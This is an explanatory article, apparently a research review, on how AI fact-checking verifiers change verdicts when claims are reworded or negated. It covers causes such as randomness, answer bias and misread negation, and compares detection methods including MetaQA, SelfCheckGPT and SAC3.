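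One possible reason is that 580 of the 800 claims are true, so a model that accepted every original claim and rejected every negation would be perfectly consistent and 72.5% accurate. Gemma 2B's averages are close to what this shortcut would produce, but they are not enough to confirm that it took the shortcut. Fine-tuning raised accuracy to 95% but consistency only to 96%, so tracking consistency alone would have missed nearly all of the improvement.

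### Logical rewordings

In April 2026, Gu and Chen tested newer models on their 350 families of logically related questions. Each question either relies on a simple fact, such as whether cats are mammals, or includes the facts needed to answer it, so failures mostly reflect how a model handles the wording. One kind of rewording, the contrapositive, turns "if it is raining, the ground is wet" into "if the ground is not wet, it is not raining". Another, quantifier rewriting, restates claims about "all" or "some".

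The first row of the table gives accuracy on the base questions. The row for each rewording gives the share of families in which the model answered both the base question and that rewording correctly.

| | GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4, high reasoning | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base question | 98.9% | 98.9% | 92.9% | 98.6% |
| Passive voice | 98.7% | 98.7% | 99.0% | 99.7% |
| Single negation | 94.6% | 98.6% | 92.3% | 99.1% |
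| Double negation | 84.6% | 93.1% | 95.4% | 98.0% |
| Contrapositive | 72.4% | 93.8% | 93.4% | 98.6% |
| Quantifier rewriting | 90.0% | 91.7% | 78.3% | 90.0% |
| All five answers correct | 60.3% | 86.6% | 86.6% | 96.9% |

The passive can score higher than the base question because not every rewording applies to every family. Claude Sonnet 4 got all five answers right in 86.9% of families, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 89.4%.

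Single negation, which matters most for checking claims, caused few failures. GPT-5.4-mini failed 139 families. Based on the rates in the table, about 80 of them included a failed contrapositive and about 54 a failed double negation. The model would have appeared much more consistent in a check limited to paraphrases and single negations. Double negatives can reveal a model's shortcuts, but they also introduce new errors.

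Reasoning before answering helped some models on some questions. With reasoning set to high, GPT-5.4-mini passed 85.4% of families, up from 60.3%. GPT-5.4 stayed at 86.6% because a rise from 50% to 94% on families with nested negations offset a fall from 92% to 20% on families about "all" and "some".

In those quantifier families, GPT-5.4 with high reasoning answered "cannot be determined" to 119 of 250 questions. Gu and Chen count all 119 answers as wrong and attribute them to excessive caution. Some of these answers may instead follow the convention in modern logic that "all A are B" does not imply "some A are B" unless at least one A exists, so a careful solver could call that inference undetermined. With the quantifier families excluded, reasoning would have raised GPT-5.4's pass rate from 85.7% to 97.7%.

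### Paraphrased questions

Paraphrases change many answers even though they keep the same logical form. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on samples from two factual benchmarks, SimpleQA and TruthfulQA, and two mathematical ones, GSM8K and MATH-500. The models had to produce an answer, such as a name or a number, instead of judging a claim.

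A language model wrote the paraphrases. The researchers discarded any that shared too many words with the original or failed either of two automatic checks of meaning. Human annotators then judged about 1,250 pairs and found that 92–98% had exactly the same meaning, depending on the benchmark. The models ran without random sampling, so changes in their answers should come from the wording.

Rewording the questions usually changed average accuracy by less than five percentage points, but individual answers were less stable. On SimpleQA, GPT-4.1 answered 38.3% of the original questions correctly, and a majority vote over all wordings gave 38.4%. But the original wording and the majority vote gave different results on 13.9% of questions, with gains on some cancelling losses on others.

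Faghih and colleagues call this share the mismatch rate. It was highest, at over 23%, for two very small models, Qwen 3 with 0.6 billion parameters on MATH-500 and Qwen 3 with 1.7 billion on TruthfulQA. For GPT-4.1 it ranged from 3% on GSM8K to 14% on SimpleQA. Within the Qwen 3 family, larger models and models that reasoned at length before answering were more stable.

The factual benchmarks grade each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted, so a switch from a wrong answer to "I don't know" counts as a mismatch even though no correct answer was lost. The 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen 3 had a mismatch rate of 21.8% on SimpleQA, but it answered only 1.1% of the original questions correctly, and the majority vote was correct on 0.6%. Correct answers can therefore account for at most 1.7 points of the mismatch, and the other 20 must be switches between wrong answers and no answer. A change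 from one wrong answer to another is not a mismatch, because both count as incorrect.

The researchers also measured the share of questions that a model answers correctly in at least one wording. For some models, this share was about 30 percentage points above ordinary accuracy. The researchers interpret the gap as knowledge that the model has but does not reliably retrieve. Some of the gap may be luck, since each extra wording gives the model another chance to guess correctly.

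To recover this knowledge, they had models paraphrase each question before answering it. On a subset of SimpleQA, six of seven models gave more correct answers, but several also guessed much more often. GPT-3.5's correct answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3% of questions, but its wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2%, so its accuracy on the questions it attempted fell from 19% to 15%.

### Questions that suggest an answer

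Users' questions often reveal the answer they expect. Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Framing QA* with 756 cases from law, medicine, finance and simulated robotics. In one legal case, a person wants to sue a retail chain and asks which office to name in the claim. The verifier might be asked whether this is a "courts" question (the right category) or whether it is a "consumer" question (a wrong one). The evidence stays the same while the question names a different category, switches between plain and negated forms, or adds a reason for one of the answers.

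Nine open models from four families, with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters, answered the questions on law, medicine and finance. In the multiple-choice version, accuracy was 55–62% when the question was neutral. When the question suggested an option without giving a reason, Mistral 7B was right 88% of the time if the suggestion was correct and 28% if it was wrong. For Llama 3.1 70B, the figures were 67% and 61%. Mistral did better than Llama with correct suggestions, probably because it tended to accept any suggestion.

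In the yes/no version, no model answered every question about even one case correctly, the most extreme result of any of these tests. A perfect score on a case is hard to get, because each case has about 63 yes/no questions on average. A model that was right 99% of the time, with independent errors, would get them all right in only 53% of cases. The nine models were right 52–61% of the time, and always answering yes would score 50%. Because they did little better than guessing, their results are weak evidence of how consistent a competent verifier would be.

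Some variants change the claim as well as the wording. In the legal example, one question is whether the case belongs under courts because the user is dissatisfied with a store that has closed. The case does belong under courts, but the expected answer is "no" because the reason given is a bad one. A verifier that judged only the category would answer "yes" and be marked wrong.

Errors also clustered in particular cases. On multiple-choice questions that suggested a wrong option, Llama 3.1 70B answered every variant correctly in 51.5% of cases. Kim and colleagues calculate that this figure would have been 1.5% if the errors had been independent.

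### Claims closer to real fact-checking

*How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026) comes closest to practical fact-checking. In it, 11 open models judged claims from published scientific papers, each against an image of a table or figure. Every claim appears once with the original evidence, which supports it, and once with altered evidence, which refutes it. A language model either inserted a single word into the claim or rewrote it in a way that researchers commonly request, such as correcting the grammar or making the text more persuasive.

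Between 2.4% and 16.8% of verdicts flipped, depending on the model, the kind of rewrite and whether the evidence supported the claim. Accuracy mostly did not change significantly. Cautious rewrites made all 11 models more likely to answer "supported", whether or not the claim was true. This is partly reasonable, because "roughly 30%" is harder to refute than "30%", but the shift remained when the researchers left out rewrites that hedged a number or a comparison.

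Some of these flips may be correct because the rewrite changed the claim's meaning. Human annotators checked four of the seven kinds of rewrite and found the meaning preserved in only 81.8% of their judgments. Other flips may be due to chance, since each verdict summarizes ten randomly sampled answers and a claim near the cutoff could flip without any rewording.

None of these tests uses claims that fact-checking organizations have investigated, and no published test appears to reword or negate such claims. *Beyond Verdicts* (2026) covers a similar subject, false or misleading scientific claims, but it measures how often three identical runs give the same verdict. Because every claim in it is false or misleading, a model that rejected everything would be perfectly consistent and always right.

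Flip rates on professionally checked claims are therefore unknown. Such claims can be vague or contain several parts, which makes them harder to paraphrase and negate than "Hanoi is the capital of Vietnam". A test would need people to check the paraphrases and negations as well as the verdicts.

### Why the rates cannot be compared directly

The tests differ in their material, in how many answers they compare and in what they count as consistent:

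| Test | Material | Answers compared | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghosh and colleagues | Facts with supplied evidence | 2 | Opposite verdicts, right or wrong |
| Gu and Chen | Logic questions | 5 | All correct |
| Faghih and colleagues | Factual and mathematical questions | Original and majority | Same result, such as "correct" |
| Kim and colleagues, yes/no version | Legal, medical and financial cases | About 63 | All correct |
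| *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* | Scientific claims with a table or figure | 2 | Same verdict |

The number of answers alone can make a large difference to how often all of them are right. If each answer is right 90% of the time and errors are independent, both answers in a pair are right 81% of the time, but all five answers in a family are right only 59% of the time. GPT-5.4-mini's 60.3% is therefore what five independent answers would give if each were right just over 90% of the time. But errors may not be independent. With the same 90% accuracy, all five answers could be right in as many as 90% of families, if the errors all fell in the same families, or as few as 50%, if each error fell in a different family.

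Scores depend just as much on whether consistent errors count as failures. Gemma 2B gave opposite verdicts on 95% of the FEVER pairs. If Ghosh and colleagues had required both verdicts to be correct, as Gu and Chen do, the same answers would have scored about 70%.

Flip rates also depend on which claims a study counts. A rate based only on claims judged correctly in their original wording measures how often rewording changes correct verdicts, but it leaves out wrong verdicts that rewording corrects.

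Difficulty affects the rates too. A verifier is less likely to change its verdict on questions it can answer correctly, so the same model can look stable on one benchmark and unstable on another. GPT-4.1's mismatch rate was more than four times as high on SimpleQA, where the model was right 38% of the time, as on GSM8K, where it was right 94% of the time.

Finally, a verifier that samples its answers at random can change its verdict even when the question stays the same. In *This Treatment Works, Right?*, Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured this. They gave eight models the abstracts of clinical trials and asked about the same treatment in positive and negative terms, such as "Does X work for Y?" and "Does X not work for Y?" Another model classified what each answer implied about the treatment's effect. Across the models, the two answers agreed 72.0% of the time on average.

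The change of framing accounts for only about 4 percentage points of the 28% disagreement. When Yun and colleagues asked the positive question twice, the answers disagreed 23.8% of the time. The difference between the two rates was statistically significant.

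## Why verdicts change

In the example at the start, the verifier accepted both the claim that humans use only 10% of their brains and its negation. This contradiction has several possible causes. The verifier might have answered differently if the user had asked the same question again. It might tend to say yes to any question, or it might have overlooked the word "not". The negation might also have been worded carelessly, so that the two sentences were not opposites. Some of these causes give little reason to doubt the original verdict, so it helps to find the cause before distrusting the verdict.

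### Random variation

A setting called temperature controls how random a language model's answers are. *Beyond Verdicts* set it to 0.1, which leaves little randomness, and submitted each of 84 false or misleading health claims three times in identical form. The three verdicts matched for 71% to 100% of claims, depending on the model, the prompt and the evidence.

With the same detailed prompt, GPT-5 gave three matching verdicts on 95% of claims when it received only the relevant passages of a study, but on 73% when it received the whole study. The rate of matching verdicts in one set-up therefore cannot be assumed to hold in another, even for the same model.

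When GPT-5 was given the whole study, its verdicts varied across three runs on 27% of claims. When three verdicts split two to one, two of the three possible pairs disagree. A check with one paraphrase compares only two answers, and on these figures two runs with the same wording would disagree on at least 18% of claims. If a paraphrase changed 18% of the verdicts in that set-up, there would be no reason to attribute the changes to the wording. In the clinical-trial test by Yun and colleagues, variation between repeated runs likewise accounted for most of the disagreement between positive and negative questions.

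Verdicts can change even on easy questions. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the best model scored 92.4% on Humanity's First Exam, a Google DeepMind test of how often models get easy questions right every time.

Researchers can remove most of the randomness by making the model always pick the most likely word. Yu, Wu and colleagues did this in *Hallucination-R1* (2026) when they trained a model to write difficult paraphrases. Users of public chatbots rarely have this option, and those chatbots also change over time.

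Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked leading AI models the same questions every day for ten weeks. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, its staff annotated the repeated answers to 22 of these questions, including some on voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Many answers were reliable, but models were clearly inconsistent in a handful of cases, including one in which a model stopped giving a coherent answer. Answers can change from one day to the next by chance, but also because the chatbot was updated or its search results changed. Full Fact's consistency criterion also covers answers to differently worded questions, so a failure on it does not identify the cause. To isolate chance, a user has to repeat the same words within a short time.

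If repeated checks of the original wording give mixed verdicts, the verdicts vary randomly. If every check gives the same verdict, chance is an unlikely reason for the verdict to change when the claim is reworded, but the original verdict may still be wrong. In one set-up of *Beyond Verdicts*, Claude Opus 4.7 gave the same verdict three times on every claim, but only 45% of its verdicts were correct.

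### Answer bias

Survey researchers use the term "acquiescence" for people's tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content. In the human study for *Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, 120 participants made 2,400 judgments about claims, half of which were true, and accepted the claim 63% of the time. Part of the excess over 50% may be due to the false claims sounding plausible rather than to acquiescence.

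Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested whether language models share the human tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content. Five models answered questions about legal texts in English, German and Polish. A neutral version of each question offered two options, such as "valid" or "void" for a contract clause. Other versions asked whether the clause was valid, whether the model agreed that it was valid, or whether the model disagreed. In English, every model answered "no" to the plain yes/no question more often than it had chosen the second option in the neutral version. This is the opposite of the human tendency, and the increase ranged from 31% to 203%.

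Braun concludes that the models lean towards the word "no", whether it signals agreement or disagreement. The answers to "do you disagree" do not fit this conclusion. Braun compares how often a model said "no" with how often it had chosen the second option, "void". But answering "no" to "do you disagree" means that the clause is valid, which is the first option. The table regroups the published counts to show how often each model rejected the first option.

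| Model | Neutral question: second option | "Do you agree?": no | "Do you disagree?": yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14% | 33% | 59% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 20% | 58% | 78% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 12% | 25% | 53% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 48% | 62% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 37% | 58% | 57% |

The last column is above the neutral figure for all five models, whereas a bias towards the word "no" would push it below. The models seem reluctant to endorse the statement, whether endorsing it requires a "yes" or a "no".

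A verifier biased towards the word "no" will answer "no" to both "is it true that the clause is valid" and "is it false that the clause is valid", which is a contradiction. A verifier biased towards rejecting statements will answer "no" and then "yes", which is consistent. It will contradict itself only when the check presents the negation as a separate statement, such as "the clause is not valid", because it will then reject both statements. A check that asks only whether the same statement is true and whether it is false would miss this second bias.

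The direction of the bias is hard to predict. On the plain yes/no question in German, Mistral gave 220% more "no" answers than the neutral baseline, while GPT-4o gave 24% fewer. Neither German nor Polish showed a clear pattern. Braun used only legal texts and one prompt for each version, so other texts or prompts could give different results.

Hasan and colleagues found that the direction of the bias also depends on the model. They had 29 models judge simple inferences with words such as "probably" and "might", mostly without written reasoning. They measured bias as accuracy on questions where the right answer was "yes" minus accuracy on questions where it was "no". The bias was +0.84 for the smallest Qwen 3, +0.10 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and −0.34 for GPT-5.4-mini. Because average accuracy can hide this bias (the smallest Qwen 3 still scored 55% overall), they also report the lower of the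 two accuracies, which was above 50% for only nine models.

Leaving out the negated questions hardly changed the results, with ten models above 50%. Negation can expose an answer bias, which shows when a verifier gives the same answer to a claim and its negation and tends to give that answer to unrelated claims too. But the bias exists without negation, so a user can measure it by asking plain questions about claims with known answers, some true and some false, in the same format as the real check.

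### Questions that invite agreement

Some negated wordings lower accuracy much more than others. Hasan and colleagues asked about the same inferences in several forms. Without negation, average accuracy was 68–71% in every form. It fell to 58% for "is it false that", 56% for "is it incorrect that" and 29% for "does it not follow that". The word "not" alone cannot explain the 29%, because accuracy on "is it not probable that" was 57%.

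To isolate the effect, the researchers replaced "incorrect" and "invalid" with "not correct" and "not valid" and changed nothing else. Average accuracy fell from 52% to 34%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered "yes" to 24% of the questions with "incorrect" or "invalid" and to 85% of those with "not correct" or "not valid". Its accuracy fell from 79% to 18%.

Sonnet's 18% accuracy on yes/no questions is far worse than guessing, so its errors must have been systematic. In conversation, a "yes" to "Is it not correct that she will be there?" often confirms that she will. If the researchers had scored the answers on that reading, Sonnet would have been right 83% of the time. Claude Opus 4.7 similarly scored 21% on the literal reading and 79% on the conversational one. Both models apparently drew the inference correctly but interpreted the question differently from the researchers who scored it.

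When a question opens with "is it not" or "does it not", a verifier may answer "yes" to mean that the claim is true. The conversion step would turn that "yes" into a verdict against the claim and record a contradiction. "Is it not true that" has the same structure, so "is it false that" is safer. The sign of this problem is a verdict that flips only on questions with these openings, while the verifier's explanation supports its original verdict.

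### Misread negation

A verifier can also fail to apply the "not" in a sentence. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) pairs ordinary questions with negated ones, such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?" Any city except Madrid correctly answers the second question. Across eight models, 28.9% to 62.6% of correct answers changed when the question was negated, including 48.0% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 60.3% for Claude Sonnet 5. In the remaining cases, the models repeated the answer that the negation had ruled out.

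Models repeated their original answer more often when they were more confident in it. Yoon and colleagues examined four open models to explain this and found that negation weakens the parts of the network that retrieve the original answer, "Madrid", and strengthens an alternative of the same kind, such as "Paris". When the original answer has strong support, negation does not weaken it enough for the alternative to replace it.

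A contradiction caused by answer bias suggests that the verifier's belief is weak, as the log-odds model showed. But a misread negation can cause a contradiction even when the belief is strong, and in this experiment every original answer was correct. A contradiction from a misread negation is therefore poor evidence against the original verdict.

The rates themselves probably do not apply to fact-checking. Yoon and colleagues used open questions rather than true/false verdicts. "What is not the capital of Spain?" is an odd question, and a model might treat the "not" as a mistake. On Gu and Chen's logic questions, recent models rarely failed a single negation.

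A test of GPT-5.2 shows that a user could easily blame negation for an effect that has another cause. *On the difficulty of producing good linguistic lies*, by Catalán Gris and Gerdes, uses 235 true statements from articles about syntax, such as "In Warlpiri, all intransitive verbs combine with an absolutive subject". (Warlpiri is an Australian language, and absolutive and ergative are grammatical cases.) They made two false versions of each statement, one a simple negation ("do not combine with an absolutive subject") and the other usually a contradiction without a negative word ("combine with an ergative subject").

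GPT-5.2 accepted 11% of the simple negations and 8% of the other contradictions. If it had tended to overlook "not", it would have accepted far more of the simple negations. Overall accuracy was 70.2% with simple negations and 72.1% with the other contradictions, a small difference that Catalán Gris and Gerdes did not test for significance.

The larger problem was that GPT-5.2 rejected 48% of the true statements. Because it also rejected 89% of their simple negations, it must have rejected both sentences in at least 37% of pairs. A general reluctance to endorse statements explains this result better than difficulty with the word "not". GPT-5.2 was less reluctant when it received the statements in lists of ten, accepting 69% of the true ones instead of 52%, and 19% of the false ones instead of 8%. The list format may not be the only reason, because the instructions for the lists were also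 more permissive, allowing for rival linguistic theories.

In a single pair of a claim and its negation, a misread negation looks like answer bias, since the verifier gives the same answer to both. The verifier's explanation can show which occurred. A verifier that calls "Madrid is not the capital of Spain" true because "Madrid is the capital" has the fact right but has missed the "not". Another test is to replace the negative wording with a positive word that means the same, such as "void" for "not valid". If the contradiction disappears, the verifier probably misread the negation.

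### Variants that change the meaning

Sometimes a verdict changes because the variant doesn't have the intended meaning, even though the verifier judges both claims correctly. In *Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, restated claims passed a check of their meaning 92.0% of the time on average over five styles. A test that uses several variants is more likely to include a faulty one. If failures in the five styles were independent, only about two-thirds of claims would have five valid restatements.

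Even this pass rate may be too high. A small language model judged the restatements, and it was told to check whether each one altered the "main assertion", which is a looser test than whether the two sentences are true in the same circumstances. One of the paper's sample variants restates the claim that Stevie Ray Vaughan was born in Dallas, Texas, as "Texas is the birthplace of the legendary blues guitarist Stevie Ray Vaughan", which drops the city. If he had been born in Houston, the original would be false and the restatement true, and a verifier that judged both correctly would appear inconsistent.

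The same sentence also adds the assumption that Vaughan was a blues guitarist. Linguists call such an assumption a presupposition, and it usually survives negation. "The blues guitarist Stevie Ray Vaughan was not born in Dallas" still implies that he played the blues. If the assumption is wrong, a verifier might reasonably reject both the variant and its negation.

Yu and colleagues had at least three graduate students compare each paraphrase with its original question, and the majority decided whether the meaning was the same. They checked the first paraphrase of each of 100 questions and found the same meaning in 83%. A language model that judged a larger set accepted 87.5%. With only 100 questions, the human figure could be off by about 7 percentage points, so the two results are compatible. The language model may still have accepted an appreciable number of faulty paraphrases. GPT-5 failed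 on only 6.2% of the questions in the larger set that it had first answered correctly, so faulty paraphrases could account for some of those failures.

The training method adds to this concern because its second stage rewarded a paraphrase only if another model then answered the question wrongly. A subtle change of meaning that the judge missed could earn the same reward as a good paraphrase. The prompt also suggested making questions harder with double negatives, which are easy to get wrong. For example, "it is false that antibiotics do not kill viruses" makes the opposite claim from "antibiotics do not kill viruses", but someone who miscounts the negatives could take it for a paraphrase.

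Cautious paraphrases rarely change a claim's meaning, but they are a weak test of whether the verdict stays consistent. Qwen3-8B kept the meaning in 98.7% of cases, according to the automatic judge, but mostly by staying close to the original words. An untrained model with 3 billion parameters varied the wording much more and kept the meaning in only 64.7% of cases.

Qualifiers such as "usually" and "may" make a claim harder to negate, because the negation has to deny the qualifier as well. Catalán Gris and Gerdes discuss the statement that certain Basque verbs "usually" take a particular auxiliary. Their proposed negation, that no such verbs take it, is only a contrary, because both statements are false if a minority of the verbs take it. For a claim that the expression of emphasis in three languages appears "related on a superficial level", GPT-5.2's reply was that the statement was too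 unspecific to falsify easily.

A faulty variant tends to produce stable verdicts with explanations that do not conflict. Both can be correct, because they answer different questions.

### Logical equivalents that mislead

Two sentences can be logically equivalent and still leave readers with different beliefs. Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao (2026) make a related argument in *Logical Soundness Is Not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* about systems that translate claims into logical formulas and approve whatever follows from verified facts. Suppose the only verified fact is that tariffs for France will go up 10%. It follows that tariffs for "either France or some other European countries" will go up 10%, because an either-or statement is true when one of its parts is true. But readers will infer, without support, that other countries might face the increase.

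Conditionals behave similarly. If tariffs will go up in any case, the claim "tariffs will go up if interest rates do not fall" is true, but readers will infer from it that a cut in interest rates would prevent the increase.

Both examples follow from the original fact but can be true when it is false, so a well-built check would not use them as paraphrases. Another of the paper's examples states the tariff increase twice, joined by "and". This is logically equivalent to stating it once, but readers may conclude that tariffs will rise twice. The contrapositives that Gu and Chen tested can also mislead. "If tariffs for France do not go up, interest rates will decrease" is equivalent to the conditional about interest rates, but it sounds as if tariffs drive interest rates.

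If a verdict covers only literal truth, logically equivalent sentences must get the same one. But fact-checkers also look for claims that are technically true but misleading, and by that standard two equivalent sentences can deserve different verdicts. The prompt should specify which standard applies. Otherwise, a verifier may judge a plainly worded claim by one standard and an awkwardly worded equivalent by the other.

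Chan and colleagues consider the objection that a system could add a second requirement to logical soundness. They reply that such a system would reject inferences that people reasonably accept, such as the step from "the central bank may raise rates" to "the central bank may not raise rates". This is a good reason not to require a claim to pass both tests, but a system could still report literal truth and misleading implications separately.

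In a proposed method called "claim expansion", a language model lists what readers would infer from a claim. The system then checks each inference and scores the claim by the share it can verify. The paper proposing the method argues for it but reports no experiment. If every inference counts equally, a claim could also score well despite one seriously false inference among many harmless ones.

### Finding the cause for one claim

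The following steps draw on these separate experiments, none of which tested them as a sequence. They start with the cheapest.

1. **Compare the sentences without the verifier.** Look for missing qualifiers, added details and double negatives. For a negation, try to imagine a case in which both sentences are false. If one exists, rewrite the variant and start again.
2. **Ask each wording five times.** Use new conversations and alternate between the wordings. If the original gets mixed verdicts, random variation may explain the flip. If it gets "true" five times and the variant gets "false" five times after conversion, chance is unlikely: were the wording irrelevant, only 2 of the 252 ways to arrange five "true" and five "false" verdicts would separate them so cleanly.
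3. **Read the explanations.** If they give the same facts but the verdicts conflict, the verifier probably misread the negation or took the question as an invitation to agree. Replace "is it not true that" with "is it false that", or the negative word with a positive one, and ask again.
4. **Remove the yes/no format.** Ask which of the two statements is true, the claim or its negation, and then ask again with the order reversed. If the verifier picks the same statement both times, answer bias probably caused the conflict. The reversed order is necessary because position matters too: when Catalán Gris and Gerdes gave GPT-5.2 two unrelated true statements, it preferred the second 61% of the time.

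Suppose a verifier accepts both the myth that people use only a tenth of their brains and its negation, each five times out of five. If it explains its answer to the negation by repeating the myth, it has missed the "not", and accepting both adds no evidence against the original verdict. If it instead explains, correctly, that people use virtually all of their brains, it has contradicted its original verdict, and the user has good reason to check that verdict against outside evidence.

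## Methods that score disagreement and flag doubtful claims

Tracing one flipped verdict to its cause takes several conversations and some judgment. A system that checks thousands of claims needs an automatic rule that scores how much the answers about each claim disagree and flags the claim as doubtful if the score reaches a threshold.

### Scoring the verdicts on a reworded answer

*SelfCheckGPT* (2023) uses a simple method that asks a model the same question several times without rewording it, with some randomness, and checks whether the new answers support the first one. A model that has learned a fact should keep repeating it, while invented details should vary. The method fails when the model gives the same wrong answer every time.

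MetaQA, the method by Yang and colleagues, uses rewording to expose these repeated errors. It works in five steps:

1. The model answers a question in one short sentence. A long answer would contain several facts and be hard to negate. To check an outside claim, a user could put the claim in place of this answer.
2. The same model writes paraphrases and negations of the answer. A paraphrase may use synonyms or turn the sentence around.
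3. The model judges each variant in a separate conversation, answering "yes", "no" or "not sure".
4. A verdict that fits the original answer scores 0, one that conflicts with it scores 1, and "not sure" scores 0.5. A "yes" therefore scores 0 for a paraphrase and 1 for a negation.
5. The system averages the scores and flags the answer if the average reaches a threshold, which is 0.5 by default.

Suppose a model states that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, and then judges five paraphrases and five negations of that statement:

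| Variants | Yes | No | Not sure | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five paraphrases | 3 (score 0 each) | 1 (score 1) | 1 (score 0.5) | 1.5 |
| Five negations | 2 (score 1 each) | 3 (score 0 each) | 0 | 2 |

The average is 3.5/10, or 0.35. The false statement passes at the default threshold, even though three of the ten verdicts conflict with it. A threshold of 0.3 would flag it.

At its default threshold of 0.5, MetaQA flags an answer only if the variants count against it at least as much as they count for it. This makes it closer to a majority vote than to a test that flags any disagreement.

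The balance between paraphrases and negations also matters. With equal numbers of each, a verifier that always gives the same answer, whether "yes", "no" or "not sure", scores exactly 0.5, and MetaQA flags it. With six paraphrases and five negations, a verifier that always answers "yes" would score 0.45 and pass. An error that is consistent across paraphrases and negations scores 0 in either case.

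For the brain myth, MetaQA scored the answer "about 10%" at 0.75, while SelfCheckGPT scored it at 0.2. At a threshold of 0.5, only MetaQA flagged the answer. Both methods would have flagged it at 0.2, and neither would have at 0.8. MetaQA's score would have been higher without the faulty double negative among the negations. Yang and colleagues found that precision varied more across repeated runs at thresholds above 0.7, and they attribute this too to faulty variants.

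### How many errors MetaQA finds

Yang and colleagues tested MetaQA on 1,582 questions. They took 817 from TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions, and updated the accepted answers to 238 of them. Another 610 came from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts, and 155 from FreshQA, which tests knowledge that can go out of date. Four models answered the questions, and each then judged variants of its own answers.

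The table shows averages over the three sets of questions at a threshold of 0.5. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong answers that the method flags.

| Model | MetaQA: precision | MetaQA: recall | SelfCheckGPT: precision | SelfCheckGPT: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.31 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.38 |
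| Llama 3 8B | 0.72 | 0.43 | 0.58 | 0.38 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.62 | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.15 |

MetaQA found more errors than SelfCheckGPT with every model, but it still missed about half of GPT-4o's. GPT-4o's error rate ranged from 17% to 28% across the three sets, so suppose 200 of 1,000 answers are wrong. At its average performance for GPT-4o, MetaQA would flag 144 answers, of which 101 are wrong. Of the 856 answers that pass, 99 would be wrong, or 12%, compared with 20% of all answers. With SelfCheckGPT, 15% of the answers that pass would be wrong.

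The missed half includes two kinds of error, which the averages do not separate. Some wrong answers, like the invented claim about the Great Wall, produced disagreement on a few variants. A lower threshold would catch these but would also flag more correct answers. Others produced no disagreement under any rewording, so no useful threshold would flag them.

The comparison may be unfair to SelfCheckGPT, which relies on random variation between a model's answers to detect doubtful claims. Yang and colleagues report running all the models at a temperature of only 0.1, although SelfCheckGPT worked best at 0.5 in their preliminary tests.

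Using more variants improved MetaQA's results with diminishing gains, as one would expect when the answers' errors are correlated. Yang and colleagues recommend ten variants. With GPT-4o, MetaQA used an average of 1,586 tokens (words or parts of words) per question, about 15 times the 104 used for a single answer. SelfCheckGPT used 1,888.

Newer models have replaced all four, and apparently no one has replicated MetaQA on current models. The survey *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) covers MetaQA and a related method, MetaRAG, which verifies variants against retrieved documents. This check could catch an error that the model repeats in every wording, if the documents contain the right information.

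### Rewording the question

Two methods that predate MetaQA reword the question instead of the answer. *SAC3* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a model says that 3691 is not prime because 7 and 13 divide it. The model gives the same verdict when asked again in the same words. But it correctly answers yes to "Can 3691 only be divided by 1 and 3691?", and it also answers two other rewordings correctly.

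SAC3 has a model rephrase the original question in several equivalent ways and discard any version that it judges to have a different meaning. A model then answers the remaining questions and compares each question-answer pair with the original pair. Comparing the answers alone could mislead, since "no" to one question can mean the same as "yes" to another. Each pair scores 0 if it means the same as the original and 1 if it doesn't, and the average is the doubt score.

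The full method also puts the original question and the rewordings to a second model. The final score is

doubt = Q + λ(M + QM)

Q is the first model's average on the reworded questions, M is the second model's average on the original question, and QM is the second model's average on the reworded questions. The weight λ sets how much the second model counts and is normally 1. The second model's answers can reveal errors that the first model repeats in every wording, unless both models make the same errors.

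Zhang and colleagues report that SAC3 reached AUROCs of 99.4% and 97.0% on two sets of yes/no questions. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher doubt score than a randomly chosen right one, so guessing gives 50%. These figures probably overstate SAC3's performance in practice. In one set, the questions are about whether a number is prime. All 500 numbers are prime, and the wrong answers are denials written by the researchers. A model that answered "yes" to every rewording would contradict all of these denials, so SAC3 would catch them even if the model couldn't recognize a prime. On two sets of open questions, SAC3 reached 88.0% and 77.2%, which is 13.8 and 6.7 percentage points higher than repeated sampling.

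Later comparisons found less benefit from rewording the question. *Consistency Is the Key* (Gupta, Panicker and colleagues, 2025) compared SelfCheckGPT with the version of SAC3 that doesn't use a second model. SelfCheckGPT did better in five of the six combinations of two small models and three question sets. It had the advantage of more samples, 20 to SAC3's five, because the researchers used each method's recommended settings.

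In *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, Wang and Zhang (2026) compared methods more evenly and on newer models, including GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2. They tested 24 methods that need only a model's answers, including SelfCheckGPT and *SPUQ* (2024) but not MetaQA. SPUQ combines rewording with random sampling, because sampling alone may not reveal how much an answer depends on the prompt. Wang and Zhang used the original question and four rewordings for SPUQ, and five sampled answers to the original question for SelfCheckGPT.

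SelfCheckGPT's average AUROC was 78.3% and SPUQ's was 77.6%. Each was ahead in six of the 12 combinations of model and question set. With GPT-5-mini, SPUQ led by 6 points on trivia questions but trailed by 2 on questions about a conversation. Rewording the question was therefore about as useful as asking it again. Asking the model five times to divide its confidence among several candidate answers averaged 82.5%, higher than either method.

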